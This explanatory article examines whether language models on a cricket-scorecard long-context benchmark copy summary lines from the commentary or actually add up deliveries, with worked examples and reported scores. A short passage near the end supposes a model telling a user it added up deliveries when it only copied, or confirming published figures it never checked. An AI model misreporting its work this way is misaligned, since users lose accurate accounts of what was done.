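# Extractive shortcuts in long-context tests: do language models copy summary lines or reason over events?

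## Event logs, running totals and the cricket scorecard task

A long-context test measures how well a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works with a very long input. The tester gives the model the whole text at once, asks a question about it and compares the reply with a known answer. The inputs range from about ten thousand to more than a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

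Some of these tests use an event log, a text that reports events one after another, such as ball-by-ball commentary on a cricket match. The model is asked for totals, and testers take a right answer as a sign that it added up the events. But real logs often already contain the totals, because human readers want them, so a model can copy them instead of adding up the events. When Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) masked such figures in cricket commentary in *Moneyball with LLMs*, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the batters' table fell from 89% to 61%.

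### From finding one fact to adding up many events

The standard early test was the needle in a haystack. In the design that *You don't need long context* (2026) describes, the tester places a sentence at a chosen depth in a long body of unrelated essays and asks for the fact it states. The test takes little work to build and is easy to lengthen by adding essays, but the answer still depends on one sentence.

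In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) argued that length alone is a poor measure of difficulty, and proposed two other properties. Scope is the minimum amount of information the task requires. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find. It rises when the wording obscures the information, when irrelevant text separates the pieces, and when the information appears in fewer places in the document. In their example, finding New York City's population in its Wikipedia article requires one snippet. Counting the article's syllables requires every word, so the scope is large, even though each word is easy to find. Most of the tests they surveyed were demanding on at most one of the two properties.

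*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test. In one half, the model has to classify a long list of short texts and report statistics about them, such as the most common label. The other half asks about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of a televised Dungeons & Dragons game. Fans had tallied the answers by hand. Most of the models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The models could classify a single text well enough but had trouble finding all the relevant pieces and combining them.

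Adding up independent pieces is still easier than updating a value step by step, at least for the one model that *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested on both. The model's retrieval accuracy stayed perfect up to 28,000 tokens and its aggregation accuracy stayed at 90% or above, but its accuracy on six-step tracking fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. The exact lengths may not carry over to other models, but the gap is wide enough that a retrieval score is a poor substitute for a tracking score.

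A total left in the text defeats the purpose of the question by turning it into another needle-in-a-haystack test. In Goldman and colleagues' terms, the total reduces the question's scope from many events to one line, and it also lowers the dispersion because the answer appears in one more place.

### Writing a scorecard from commentary

Text-to-table generation is the task of reading a text and filling in a table from it. Early work treated it mainly as extraction, which means finding a stated value and copying it. Later versions require values that the model has to count. SporTabSet, which Upadhyay and colleagues first released as CMT-Bench in October 2025, is one of these later versions. Its base cricket set contains 498 innings from one-day internationals. An innings is one team's turn to bat, and each one in the set lasts about 300 balls. The commentary comes from the website Cricinfo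 and averages about 9,000 tokens, which is short by current standards, but the task is difficult because so many of those tokens matter.

The model receives the commentary and a short list of scoring rules, and returns one table for the batters and one for the bowlers. The researchers computed the correct answers with a program that parses each ball and adds up the results. On complete innings, the program's tables matched the official ones 99.7% of the time.

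A single ball changes several cells at once. If a batter hits it for four, his runs, balls faced and fours all go up, and so do the bowler's balls and runs conceded. The state is the set of values that are true after a given event, such as each player's runs so far. State tracking means working out the state by applying each event in turn:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the event at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the state just before it, and $f$ stands for the scoring rules. Every count is zero in the starting state $s_0$. If the log has $T$ events, the scorecard comes directly from the last state, $s_T$.

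A model can track state without processing the log ball by ball. Most scorecard values are sums, which can be added in any order, so a model could collect all of one batter's deliveries from across the log and add up the runs at the end. This still counts as state tracking because changing the runs scored off one delivery would change the total, whereas a figure copied from a summary line would stay the same.

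### One over, worked by hand

The example needs only a little cricket. A bowler delivers the ball to one of two batters, who score runs by hitting it. An over is a set of six legal deliveries by one bowler. A wide is an illegal delivery, too far from the batter to hit. It costs the bowler a run and he must bowl again, but the batter gets neither a run nor a ball faced. A dismissal ends a batter's innings, and the bowler gets credit for a wicket unless the dismissal was a run out or one of a few rarer kinds. Strike rate is runs per 100 balls faced. A maiden is an over in which the bowler concedes no runs. (Scorers normally leave out byes and leg byes, runs taken without the bat touching the ball, when they charge runs to the bowler. The rules in SporTabSet's prompt include them. The over below has neither.)

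In this invented over, Reed bowls to Khan and Silva. Each row gives the state after the event.

| Step | Event | Khan: runs (balls) | Silva: runs (balls) | Reed: legal balls / runs / wickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reed to Khan, no run | 0 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | Reed to Khan, FOUR | 4 (2) | 0 (0) | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 3 | Reed to Khan, 1 run | 5 (3) | 0 (0) | 3 / 5 / 0 |
| 4 | Reed to Silva, 1 wide | 5 (3) | 0 (0) | 3 / 6 / 0 |
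| 5 | Reed to Silva, 1 run | 5 (3) | 1 (1) | 4 / 7 / 0 |
| 6 | Reed to Khan, 2 runs | 7 (4) | 1 (1) | 5 / 9 / 0 |
| 7 | Reed to Khan, OUT | 7 (5) | 1 (1) | 6 / 9 / 1 |

After the seventh event the log has one more line: "Khan c Cole b Reed 7 (5b 1x4 0x6) SR: 140.00". Cole caught the ball, Reed bowled it, and Khan made 7 runs off 5 balls with one four and no sixes. The finished batters' table is:

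| Batter | Runs | Balls | Fours | Sixes | Strike rate | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 140.00 | c Cole b Reed |
| Silva | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100.00 | not out |

Reed's row in the bowlers' table shows 6 balls, 9 runs, 1 wicket, 1.0 overs and no maidens. The two tables can be checked against each other. The batters faced 5 + 1 = 6 balls, which matches Reed's six legal deliveries, and their 8 runs plus 1 for the wide equal the 9 he conceded.

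Every value in Khan's row is also in the last line, so a model can fill in that row without reading the deliveries. Silva is still batting and has no such line, so the model has to find the two deliveries to Silva and recognize that one of them does not count as a ball faced. The model can get Reed's wicket from "b Reed", but it has to work out his balls and runs from the deliveries.

A real stretch of commentary can have no summary line. Upadhyay and colleagues print a five-over sample in which Muzarabani and Chatara bowl to Tamim and Litton Das. Nobody gets out, so every value has to come from the deliveries. The batters score 13 runs and the bowlers concede 15, because each bowler delivers one wide. Muzarabani's wide comes in his first over, when nobody scores with the bat. A model that skipped the wide would wrongly record that over as a maiden.

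### The summary lines in a raw feed

A summary line is a line in the event log that gives part of the state directly. Cricket feeds contain three main kinds, and all three appear in CricketArchive's *England second innings*, a ball-by-ball log of a 271-run innings.

| Kind of line | Example from CricketArchive | What a model can copy | What it must still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal line | Duckett b Deep 25 (15 balls, 5x4, 0x6) | The dismissed batter's runs, balls, fours and sixes | Rows of batters who are not out; bowlers' balls and runs |
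| End-of-over block | Duckett 21*, 12 balls, Pope 4*, 6 balls, Siraj 2-0-23-1 | Runs and balls of the two current batters; the bowler's overs, maidens, runs and wickets | The current batters' fours and sixes |
| Running score | England 26-1 | The team's runs and wickets lost | Every player's row |

An asterisk marks a batter who is not out, and 2-0-23-1 means two overs, no maidens, 23 runs and one wicket. If Reed's over ended with a block like this, the block would include "Silva 1*, 1 balls, Reed 1-0-9-1", leaving almost nothing in the example to count.

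The three kinds also differ in how long they stay accurate. A dismissed batter normally does not bat again in the innings, so his line gives his final figures wherever it appears in the log. An end-of-over block goes out of date as soon as the next ball changes one of its values. Siraj's 2-0-23-1 had become 12-3-57-1 by his last over, so a model that copies has to search for the later line, which takes some care but no addition.

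Together, the two kinds of line leave very little to work out for the England innings. Dismissal lines cover ten of the eleven batters, and the last block for each of the five bowlers gives his final figures. The closing block shows Bashir, who was not out, with 12 runs off 12 balls. Only his boundaries, one four and one six, have to be counted from the deliveries. The strike rates have to be calculated from runs and balls faced.

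Feeds vary, so the same question can be a copying task on one website and a counting task on another. Sky Sports' live commentary on an Indian Premier League match ends its account of one dismissal with "Jason Roy Bowled for 45", which gives his runs but not the balls he faced. Its end-of-over summaries give the bowler's name, the runs from the over, and the team's score and run rate, but no batter's figures. A model could work out the runs a bowler conceded by adding up these over totals instead of his individual deliveries. This is less work but can give the wrong total. For example, the ten runs listed for the 18th over, bowled by Yash Thakur, include a leg bye, which is not charged to the bowler.

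Judging by the parser that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, the Cricinfo feed behind SporTabSet seems to have had summary blocks of its own. The parser cuts off each ball's text at certain markers, including "CRR:" (current run rate), "end of over" and "SR:" (strike rate). The first two remove the end-of-over material. In a dismissal line, the batter's runs and balls come before "SR:", so the parser keeps them. In the worked example, it would drop Khan's 140.00 but keep his 7 (5b 1x4 0x6). This step can therefore leave batters' figures in the text while removing bowlers' figures.

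### Scoring the tables

A model might get Khan's row right but count the wide as a ball faced by Silva. It would then give Silva 1 run off 2 balls, with a strike rate of 50.00 instead of 100.00. Excluding the dismissal column, which contains text, the batters' table has ten cells in two rows and five columns.

A single miscounted delivery makes two of the ten values wrong, so cell accuracy, the share of individual values that are right, is 80%. Row accuracy is the share of player rows with no errors. It is 50% because both errors are in Silva's row, while Khan's is entirely correct. Column accuracy is the share of statistics columns with no errors. It is 60% because the errors affect balls and strike rate but not runs, fours or sixes.

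None of these measures takes account of how far off a wrong value is. Root mean squared error (RMSE) does. For $N$ cells with predicted values $\hat{y}_i$ and true values $y_i$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

The errors are 1 for the balls and 50 for the strike rate, so the RMSE is $\sqrt{(1 + 2500)/10}$, or about 15.8. Without the strike-rate column, the same mistake gives an RMSE of $\sqrt{1/8}$, or about 0.35, which is some 45 times smaller. An RMSE for a batters' table is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes strike rate. Upadhyay and colleagues also report symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which in its usual form divides each error by the average of the predicted and true values. By SMAPE, Silva's two wrong cells count equally, at 67% each.

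A model can fill in a cell correctly without counting. Silva's fours and sixes are both zero, so a model that writes zero whenever it finds no figure gets them right. The 80% in this example includes those two cells and five that the model could have copied from Khan's dismissal line. Silva's single run is the only correct value in the table that the model would have needed the deliveries to work out.

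## What makes copying a summary line a shortcut

A model that fills in Khan's row from his dismissal line makes no mistake, because the figures are correct and the tester supplied the line. Copying becomes a problem when the tester treats the score as evidence that the model added up the deliveries. A definition of the shortcut therefore has to cover the tester's claim as well as the text.

### Four conditions

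Extraction, or copying a stated value, is an extractive shortcut when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The summary line is in the input.
2. The line fixes the answer that the tester counts as right.
3. The model can find the line by local lookup.
4. The tester presents the score as evidence of state tracking.

Local lookup means finding a line by a name or label and reading the value from it, without working through the events. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) calls needle-in-a-haystack tests "notoriously local" because a model that has found the right spot doesn't need the rest of the text. Khan's dismissal line is just as local, since it begins with his name.

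The table changes the worked example so that one condition fails at a time.

| Condition that fails | Changed example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The line is in the input | The log stops at "Reed to Khan, OUT" | Find the five deliveries to Khan and add 0, 4, 1, 2 and 0 |
| The line fixes the answer | The line reads "Khan out for a single-figure score" | Count as before, with the range narrowed to 0–9 |
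| The model can find it by local lookup | The line reads "The batter who faced more balls made 7 (5b 1x4 0x6)" | Count the balls each batter faced before giving the figures to Khan |
| The score is offered as evidence of state tracking | The log is the same, but the tester reports how well models find figures in commentary | Copy the line, which is the skill under test |

Whether an answer counts as a local lookup is a matter of degree. Working out which of two batters faced more balls is quick for a single over, but for a full innings it would take almost as much counting as the original question.

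The conditions apply to single answers, so one table can mix the two kinds. Khan's row meets all four, and Silva's fails the first.

The raw version of SporTabSet meets the fourth condition. Upadhyay and colleagues write that earlier methods offer "limited insight into how well models maintain state", and they built the benchmark to provide that insight. After inspecting the unusually high scores by hand, they identified the dismissal lines as "high-salience extractive cues" and masked those lines in their main cricket analyses.

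Meeting the conditions only shows that a shortcut is available. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, separate shortcut opportunities, which lie in the data, from the decision rule a model uses. A model could ignore Khan's dismissal line, add up his deliveries and get the same 7. Finding out whether it copied or added takes another experiment, such as a conflict test, in which the tester edits the line to disagree with the events.

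### Memorised answers, correlated features and word overlap

A model can also get a scorecard right because it saw the scorecard in training. The answer then comes from the model's memory instead of the input, so the first condition fails. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to a student who learns a history chapter by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam.

Testers can check for memorised answers by asking the questions without the text. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models this way on a benchmark of invented biographies, and both failed. A model that copies summary lines would also fail, since it would have nothing to copy from. The check can therefore rule out memorisation in a benchmark that still allows the extractive shortcut.

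The same goes for using invented text. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, use the term short-circuiting for cases in which a model relies on stored knowledge "or other shortcuts" instead of doing the intended task. They generated their passages synthetically, partly to prevent this. Synthetic text does protect against memorisation. But Khan's innings is synthetic as well, and anyone can copy his score. (For the cricket data, Upadhyay and colleagues look for memorisation separately, by comparing older matches with newer ones.)

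A correlated feature is something in the input that tends to go with the right answer without stating it. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and many of their examples involve correlated features. In one example, BERT, an early language model, was tested on understanding arguments. Detecting the word "not" was enough to pick the correct line of argument more often than chance. BERT's performance fell to chance once researchers removed such correlations from the dataset.

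Cricket tables have correlated features too, and SporTabSet's prompt tells the model to write 0 for any number it does not know. A correct zero for Silva's sixes may therefore be only a good guess about batters in general. The model cannot have extracted it, because no line in the log gives that number.

"Khan c Cole b Reed 7", by contrast, means that Khan made 7. This makes copying more reliable than most of the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues describe. Copying dismissal lines works for new players, teams and seasons, and fails only where the lines are missing or wrong, whereas a rule based on "not" fails as soon as the mix of examples changes. Testing on unfamiliar matches would not expose the copying, although it is a good way to expose correlated features.

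Word overlap between a question and a passage helps a model find the passage. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a needle test that keeps this overlap to a minimum. In one example, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. If the text mentioned Dresden, the model could find the sentence by matching the word.

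The question about Khan shares his name with the dismissal line and with the lines for all five of his deliveries. This overlap lets a model find the relevant lines by local lookup, but only the dismissal line gives his total. Whether the model then copies or counts depends on what the lines it finds contain. If a tester replaced every name in the question with a description, as in the opera house example, but left the total in the log, the model would need more knowledge to find the total but still wouldn't have to add anything up.

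### Shallow computation that still tracks state

The word "shortcut" has a very different meaning in the theory of state tracking. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study machines that read a sequence of inputs and update a state after each one:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

This is the scorecard rule in different notation, with $q$ for the state, $\sigma$ for the event and $\delta$ for the rules. The obvious way to run such a machine takes one step per event. A Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of events. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it computes the states exactly and its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

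One method is to combine neighbouring values in pairs and repeat until one remains. Khan's deliveries scored 0, 4, 1, 2 and 0. The first round of pairing gives 4, 3 and 0, the second gives 7 and 0, and the third gives 7. An innings of 300 deliveries would take nine rounds instead of 300 steps. Liu and colleagues proved that a Transformer can track any machine with a finite number of states in this way, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. Some machines need even fewer layers. A single layer can work out whether a switch ends up on or off by counting all the flips at once and checking whether the count is odd.

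These are shortcuts through the computation, and they count as state tracking because every relevant event still affects the result.

A stricter definition that required one step per event would exclude the methods researchers have found in practice. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements, then examined the models' internal activity. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One combined neighbouring groups of rearrangements, much as in the pairing above. The other first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out some possible orders, and then combined groups to find the right one. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

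Such methods can be fragile. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained did worse on sequence lengths they had not seen in training. A model that tracks state may therefore still fail on a longer log, so failure alone is not evidence that it was copying.

### What one line does to the difficulty of the task

In the England log on CricketArchive, Duckett made 25 off 15 balls. A model can get that score from his dismissal line alone, but without the line it has to find all 15 deliveries among those to his partners.

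This is a drop in scope, the amount of information a task requires. Goldman and colleagues describe that requirement both as the information "canonically" required for a task and, when they define scope, as the minimal quantity needed. The two are the same in a log without summary lines. They differ for Duckett, because the canonical way to produce a scorecard uses the deliveries, while the minimal way uses only the dismissal line. The tester designs the test with the canonical requirement in mind, but a model can earn the credit by meeting only the minimal one.

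The dismissal line also lowers dispersion, and not only by adding another place to find the answer. It gives Duckett's finished figures in one place, whereas the deliveries to him are spread out among other text and their effect on the score can be unclear, as with a wide.

A dismissal line is also easy to spot because it is mostly numbers, in a format unlike the prose around it. Yang and colleagues found that models retrieve numbers much more easily than other kinds of facts. They also found that passages that don't fit their surroundings are easier to retrieve than those that do, and that this matters more as the task gets harder. Neither finding comes from cricket, but both suggest that models will find these lines easily. Hengle and colleagues call information "a priori identifiable" when surface cues alone are enough to pick it out.

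### Harder cases for the definition

A running total followed by more events does not give the final answer, but it shortens the task. If a log states $s_k$, the state after event $k$, the model only has to apply events $k+1$ to the final event $T$. A total at ball 240 of a 300-ball innings therefore reduces a test of tracking over 300 balls to one over 60. Copying the total can also earn partial credit. Suppose the log gives Khan's figures after his third ball as "5 (3b 1x4 0x6)", and he then faces two more balls and adds runs without hitting a boundary. Copying that line gives the wrong runs, balls and strike rate but the right fours and sixes, which are two of the five cells.

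When the last value of a running score is the answer, as with a bowler's figures in his last end-of-over block, copying it is still an extractive shortcut because it takes no addition. But the lookup is less local, since the model has to determine that no later block exists.

Jain and Velingker give some reason to think this matters. They had models search a list of about 128,000 tokens for a run of words that met certain constraints, asking for any such run in one version and all of them in another. The list contained exactly one, so the correct answer was the same. Most models still did much worse when asked for all of them, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. A bowler who finishes halfway through the innings poses a similar problem, while the team's final score is easier because it comes at the end of the log. A model that gives a wrong bowling figure may therefore have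 copied an old block accurately rather than miscounted.

If a model writes its own tally as it reads, such as "Khan: 0, 4, 5, 7, 7", and then copies the last number into the table, it is tracking state. The tally was not in the input, and different deliveries would have led to a different tally. Liu and colleagues found that a Transformer trained to write out intermediate steps readily learns the step-by-step solution that it does not otherwise learn. If the tester gave the same tally to a second model along with the commentary, it would be a summary line, because the second model would not have worked it out itself.

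SporTabSet's prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", but it also tells the model to return only the two tables, with no prose. A model that strictly followed the second instruction would have no visible place to keep a tally.

If the summary line wrongly gave Khan 9 runs, whether a model that copied it was marked right would depend on where the tester got the answer key. SporTabSet's cricket key comes from the deliveries, so the copied answer would be marked wrong. If the key came from a published scorecard with the same error, the copied answer would be marked right, and a model that counted carefully would be marked wrong. This is why the second condition refers to the answer that the tester counts as right.

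In the worked over, Khan's dismissal reads "c Cole b Reed", and no other line mentions Cole. His name can't be calculated from other lines, so a model can only fill in that cell by copying. Copying is therefore not a shortcut here, and the cell should not count towards a measure of state tracking.

### The sensible-reader objection

A cricket fan who wants to know Khan's score will read it off the dismissal line, which exists so that nobody has to add up the deliveries. A model that ignored the line and recounted 300 balls would be slower and more expensive, and quite possibly less accurate. On this view, a tester who deletes the lines penalises good judgment and replaces a real document with one that no reader would come across.

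The wording of SporTabSet's prompt partly supports the objection. The instruction is to "Extract the final batsman and bowler scorecards by aggregating across the commentary." In the raw version, the dismissal lines are part of the commentary, and the prompt does not forbid using them. But the prompt also includes detailed rules for how wides, no-balls and byes affect each count, which would be of little use to a model that was supposed to copy.

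The objection is right about the model, but it does not justify the tester's claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. The paper separates the phenomenon from the task and the metric that stand in for it. In the cricket case, the phenomenon is state tracking, the task is filling in a scorecard, and the metric might be cell accuracy. A sensible reader's method can be ideal for filling in the scorecard and still reveal nothing about state tracking.

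A high score on raw commentary is good evidence that a model can produce scorecards from commentary with dismissal lines in it, which may be all that someone building a product on that feed needs to know. But it is weak evidence that the model can keep track of 300 events, because a model without that ability could get most of the same marks. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a principle from animal psychology and propose that testers never attribute a result to a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the tester, but the model may still be able to count.

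Models can be better at finding facts than at reasoning over them. Yang and colleagues built their reasoning questions by adding simple steps, such as working out an age difference, to questions that required finding several facts. Three of the tested models scored over 85% on finding and understanding facts, but the best reasoning score of any model was 66.5%. A test meant to measure reasoning will tend to overstate models' ability if they can answer its questions by finding facts alone.

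The complaint about artificial documents is harder to dismiss. Removing lines that real feeds contain reduces ecological validity, a test's relevance to real-world settings, which Bean and colleagues list as one aspect of construct validity. A tester can address this by reporting two scores, using the one on the raw feed to show how useful the model is on that feed and the one on the edited feed as better evidence of how well it counts.

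Many benchmark papers don't examine whether their scores support their claims. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Bean and colleagues recommend saying what a contested phenomenon excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. Designers of a test built on event logs could specify that copying a stated total is not state tracking.

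Copying becomes a fault in the model when the user needs the events counted, because a sensible reader would then go back to them. Suppose a scorer asks a model to check the published figures against the ball-by-ball record. A model that copies the figures will report that they match the record even when they contain errors. The model is also at fault if it copies Khan's 5 from a summary line when two more deliveries to him follow, or if it tells the user that it added up the deliveries when it did not.

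A model may also copy because it cannot count reliably. While the feed supplies the totals, its answers will look the same as those of a model that copies to save effort. The two will differ on a batter like Silva, who is still batting and has no summary line to copy.

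## Scores on cricket commentary with and without summary lines

A tester can measure how much a score depends on summary lines by running the same models on the same commentary with and without those lines. Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues did this with six models in *CMT-Bench* (2025). They then revised the paper under a new title for *Findings of the ACL* (July 2026), adding a second sport and changing some of the models. In both versions, every model gets far fewer of the batters' figures right without the summary lines. Other numbers differ between the versions, and several statements in the text do not match the tables.

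### The innings and the answer key

The first version covers 498 innings from one-day internationals between 2006 and 2025, and 116 innings from the 2025 Indian Premier League. The league plays T20 cricket, in which an innings lasts 20 overs, or about 120 balls. The researchers kept only lines that name a bowler and a batter and report an outcome such as "no run" or "OUT", which removed weather reports, advertisements and interviews.

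The researchers also made shorter samples by cutting some innings off after 120, 180 or 240 balls, which brought the totals to 1,362 one-day samples and 270 T20 samples. Both versions of the paper report more than 6,500 cricket commentaries, but the number of separate innings is much smaller. The 6,500 figure seems to count each sample four times, once in its original form and once for each of three rewordings used in other tests (4 × 1,632 = 6,528).

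The published version no longer lists the T20 innings. It adds 1,988 basketball games from ESPN, for which the model has to fill in ten statistics for each of about 24 players. Basketball play-by-play has no dismissal lines, so scores with and without them can't be compared. The four models in the published version got between 29% and 61% of the basketball cells right, similar to their scores for cricket batters without summary lines. The tasks are too different for this similarity to mean much, but the basketball results show that models also score low on logs with no lines removed.

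The program that produces the correct cricket tables splits the commentary at the ball numbers, finds the bowler's and batter's names on either side of the word "to", and updates the two players' totals from each outcome. After a wide or a no-ball (another kind of illegal delivery), the next ball must have the same number, and the program skips any ball that breaks the sequence. Besides the 99.7% match with official scorecards on complete innings, Upadhyay and colleagues report that hand checks of the shortened samples found 99.3% of the cells and all of the names correct.

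The answer key is therefore accurate, but for bowlers it conflicts with the prompt. The program leaves byes and leg byes out of a bowler's runs, whereas the prompt includes them. A model that follows the prompt exactly will be marked wrong on a bowler's runs whenever a bye or leg bye comes off his bowling, and it may also miss a maiden. This lowers the bowling scores both with and without summary lines, so it should not affect the difference between them much, but it makes them a poor measure of how well models count. The batters' table is unaffected because the prompt and the program both exclude byes.

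### The prompt, the models and the scoring

The prompt contains no worked examples. It specifies an output of two lines of JSON, a plain-text data format, with one line per table. Each line holds a series of lists: all the batters' names, then all their runs, then all their balls faced, and so on. The model writes the table column by column and must keep every list in the same order. If it leaves one number out of a list, every later number in that list is matched to the wrong player.

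In the published version, replies to this prompt averaged 359 tokens, about the length needed for the two tables. The models therefore showed almost no working, despite the instruction to think step by step.

The first version tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama (70B and 8B) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72B and 7B). The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For the main comparison with and without summary lines, the published version keeps Gemini, Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and replaces the other three with GPT-4.1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low.

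To score a reply, a program pairs the names in the model's table with those in the correct table, allowing for small differences in spelling. It then compares the numbers, which must match exactly.

### Batters' figures with and without the lines

These are the results for one-day cricket in the first version. Each pair shows the percentage right with summary lines, then without them.

| Model | Batters' cells | Batters' rows | Bowlers' cells | Bowlers' rows |
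|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 → 49 | 80 → 17 | 55 → 45 | 18 → 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 → 39 | 78 → 8 | 41 → 37 | 4 → 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 → 39 | 78 → 8 | 41 → 37 | 3 → 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85 → 34 | 75 → 6 | 37 → 38 | 1 → 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72 → 24 | 48 → 2 | 21 → 21 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84 → 29 | 74 → 3 | 35 → 32 | 1 → 1 |

The published version repeats the comparison with four models. It leaves out row accuracy but includes RMSE, for which lower is better.

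| Model | Batters' cells (%) | Batters' RMSE | Bowlers' cells (%) | Bowlers' RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89 → 61 | 4.68 → 9.82 | 52 → 51 | 7.28 → 7.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 → 49 | 4.26 → 13.82 | 55 → 43 | 4.93 → 7.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 → 39 | 6.71 → 19.76 | 42 → 40 | 18.14 → 11.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80 → 34 | 11.10 → 19.19 | 37 → 38 | 23.27 → 12.23 |

For the three models in both tables, the batters' scores without the summary lines are identical, but the scores with them are two to five points lower in the published version. These changes are small compared with the drops of 37 to 46 points when the lines are removed.

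The lines also make differences between models look smaller. In the first version, GPT-4o mini trails Gemini on batters' cells by 5 points with the lines and by 20 without them. In the published version, the gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini grows from 3 points to 12 when the lines are removed. Scores on a feed with dismissal lines are therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for a feed without them.

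When the summary lines were removed, GPT-4.1's average percentage error (SMAPE) on batters rose from 4% to 14%, so many of its wrong figures must have been close to the correct ones. Qwen's error rose from 12% to 40%.

Even the lower scores include some cells that need no counting. In a separate test, Upadhyay and colleagues asked four models to fill in the batters' table from only the batters' names, the tournament, the venue and the date, with no commentary. On matches from 2025, which the models had little or no chance to see in training, they still got 16% to 22% of the cells right. Most of these were probably safe guesses, such as zero sixes. GPT-4o mini, which was not among the four, scored 29% without summary lines, not far above what larger models scored without commentary.

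### Why whole rows fall hardest

When the commentary includes dismissal lines, a model can fill in a whole row from one of them, so row accuracy is close to cell accuracy. Gemini gets 80% of rows and 89% of cells right.

Without the summary line, the model has to work out each count separately, and a single mistake makes the row wrong. Gemini lost 45% of its correct cells and 79% of its correct rows. GPT-4o mini lost 65% and 96%, respectively. Qwen 7B's row score fell by slightly fewer percentage points than its cell score, but only because it had few correct rows to lose.

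Row accuracy can be no higher than accuracy on the hardest statistic. For Gemini that is balls faced, which it got right for 21% of batters without the summary lines. It got the whole row right for 17%, so when it had the ball count right, it had the rest of the row right about four times out of five.

That is more than chance would produce. Gemini got runs right for 39% of batters, so if its mistakes on runs and balls had been independent, it would have got both right for only about 8%. The correct rows probably belong mostly to batters with short innings, because the model has few chances to get any of the figures wrong for a batter who makes 2 off 5 balls.

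### Balls faced, runs and sixes

In the first version, Upadhyay and colleagues also break the scores down by statistic. The table below shows three of Gemini's results. For comparison, the last column shows how many deliveries contribute to each of Tamim's totals. Tamim, one of the two batters in the five-over sample, made 9 runs off 14 balls.

| Statistic | With lines | Without lines | Deliveries that add to Tamim's total |
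|---|---|---|---|
| Balls faced | 85% | 21% | 14 |
| Runs | 88% | 39% | 3 |
| Sixes | 98% | 91% | 0 |

The more deliveries a total depends on, the further accuracy falls. Every legal ball to Tamim adds one to his balls faced, but only three of them produced runs (two fours and a single). If a model has the same chance $p$ of mishandling each relevant delivery, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of getting a total that depends on $n$ deliveries right is

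$$P(\text{right}) = (1-p)^n$$

With an invented error rate of 3% per delivery, the formula gives a 91% chance of a correct total when the total depends on 3 deliveries, 65% for 14 and 22% for 50. Real mistakes won't follow the formula exactly because, for example, two errors can cancel out, and a model may estimate a total without counting. But the formula shows how a model that handles nearly every delivery correctly could still get most long totals wrong.

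Gemini did much worse on a batter's balls faced than on his runs, even though balls faced only go up by one at a time, while runs can go up by one, two, four or six. This suggests that it had more trouble finding every delivery than adding up the numbers.

The score for sixes overstates how well a model reads the deliveries. Many batters hit none, so a model that writes 0 by default can get most of this column right. Sixes make up a fifth of the cells and contribute about 18 of the 49 points Gemini scores without the summary lines. Gemini's average over the other four statistics falls from about 87% with the summary lines to about 39% without them.

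A mistake in runs or balls faced usually makes the strike rate wrong as well. The bowlers' table has a similar overlap, because overs are another way of writing the number of balls. A cell score therefore gives extra weight to some mistakes, and two models with the same score may have made different numbers of counting errors.

One of the bowling entries in this breakdown must be wrong. The first version lists Gemini's accuracy on wickets as 23% with the summary lines and 25% without them. Given its scores on the other four bowling statistics, its accuracy on wickets would have to be about 89% and 83% to produce the listed overall bowling scores of 55% and 45%.

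### Shorter matches

Five of the six models had lower cell accuracy for batters in T20 innings than in one-day innings. These results, from the tables of Upadhyay and colleagues, do not support their statement that models scored much higher on T20. Models should find the counting easier in T20 because an innings has fewer than half as many balls.

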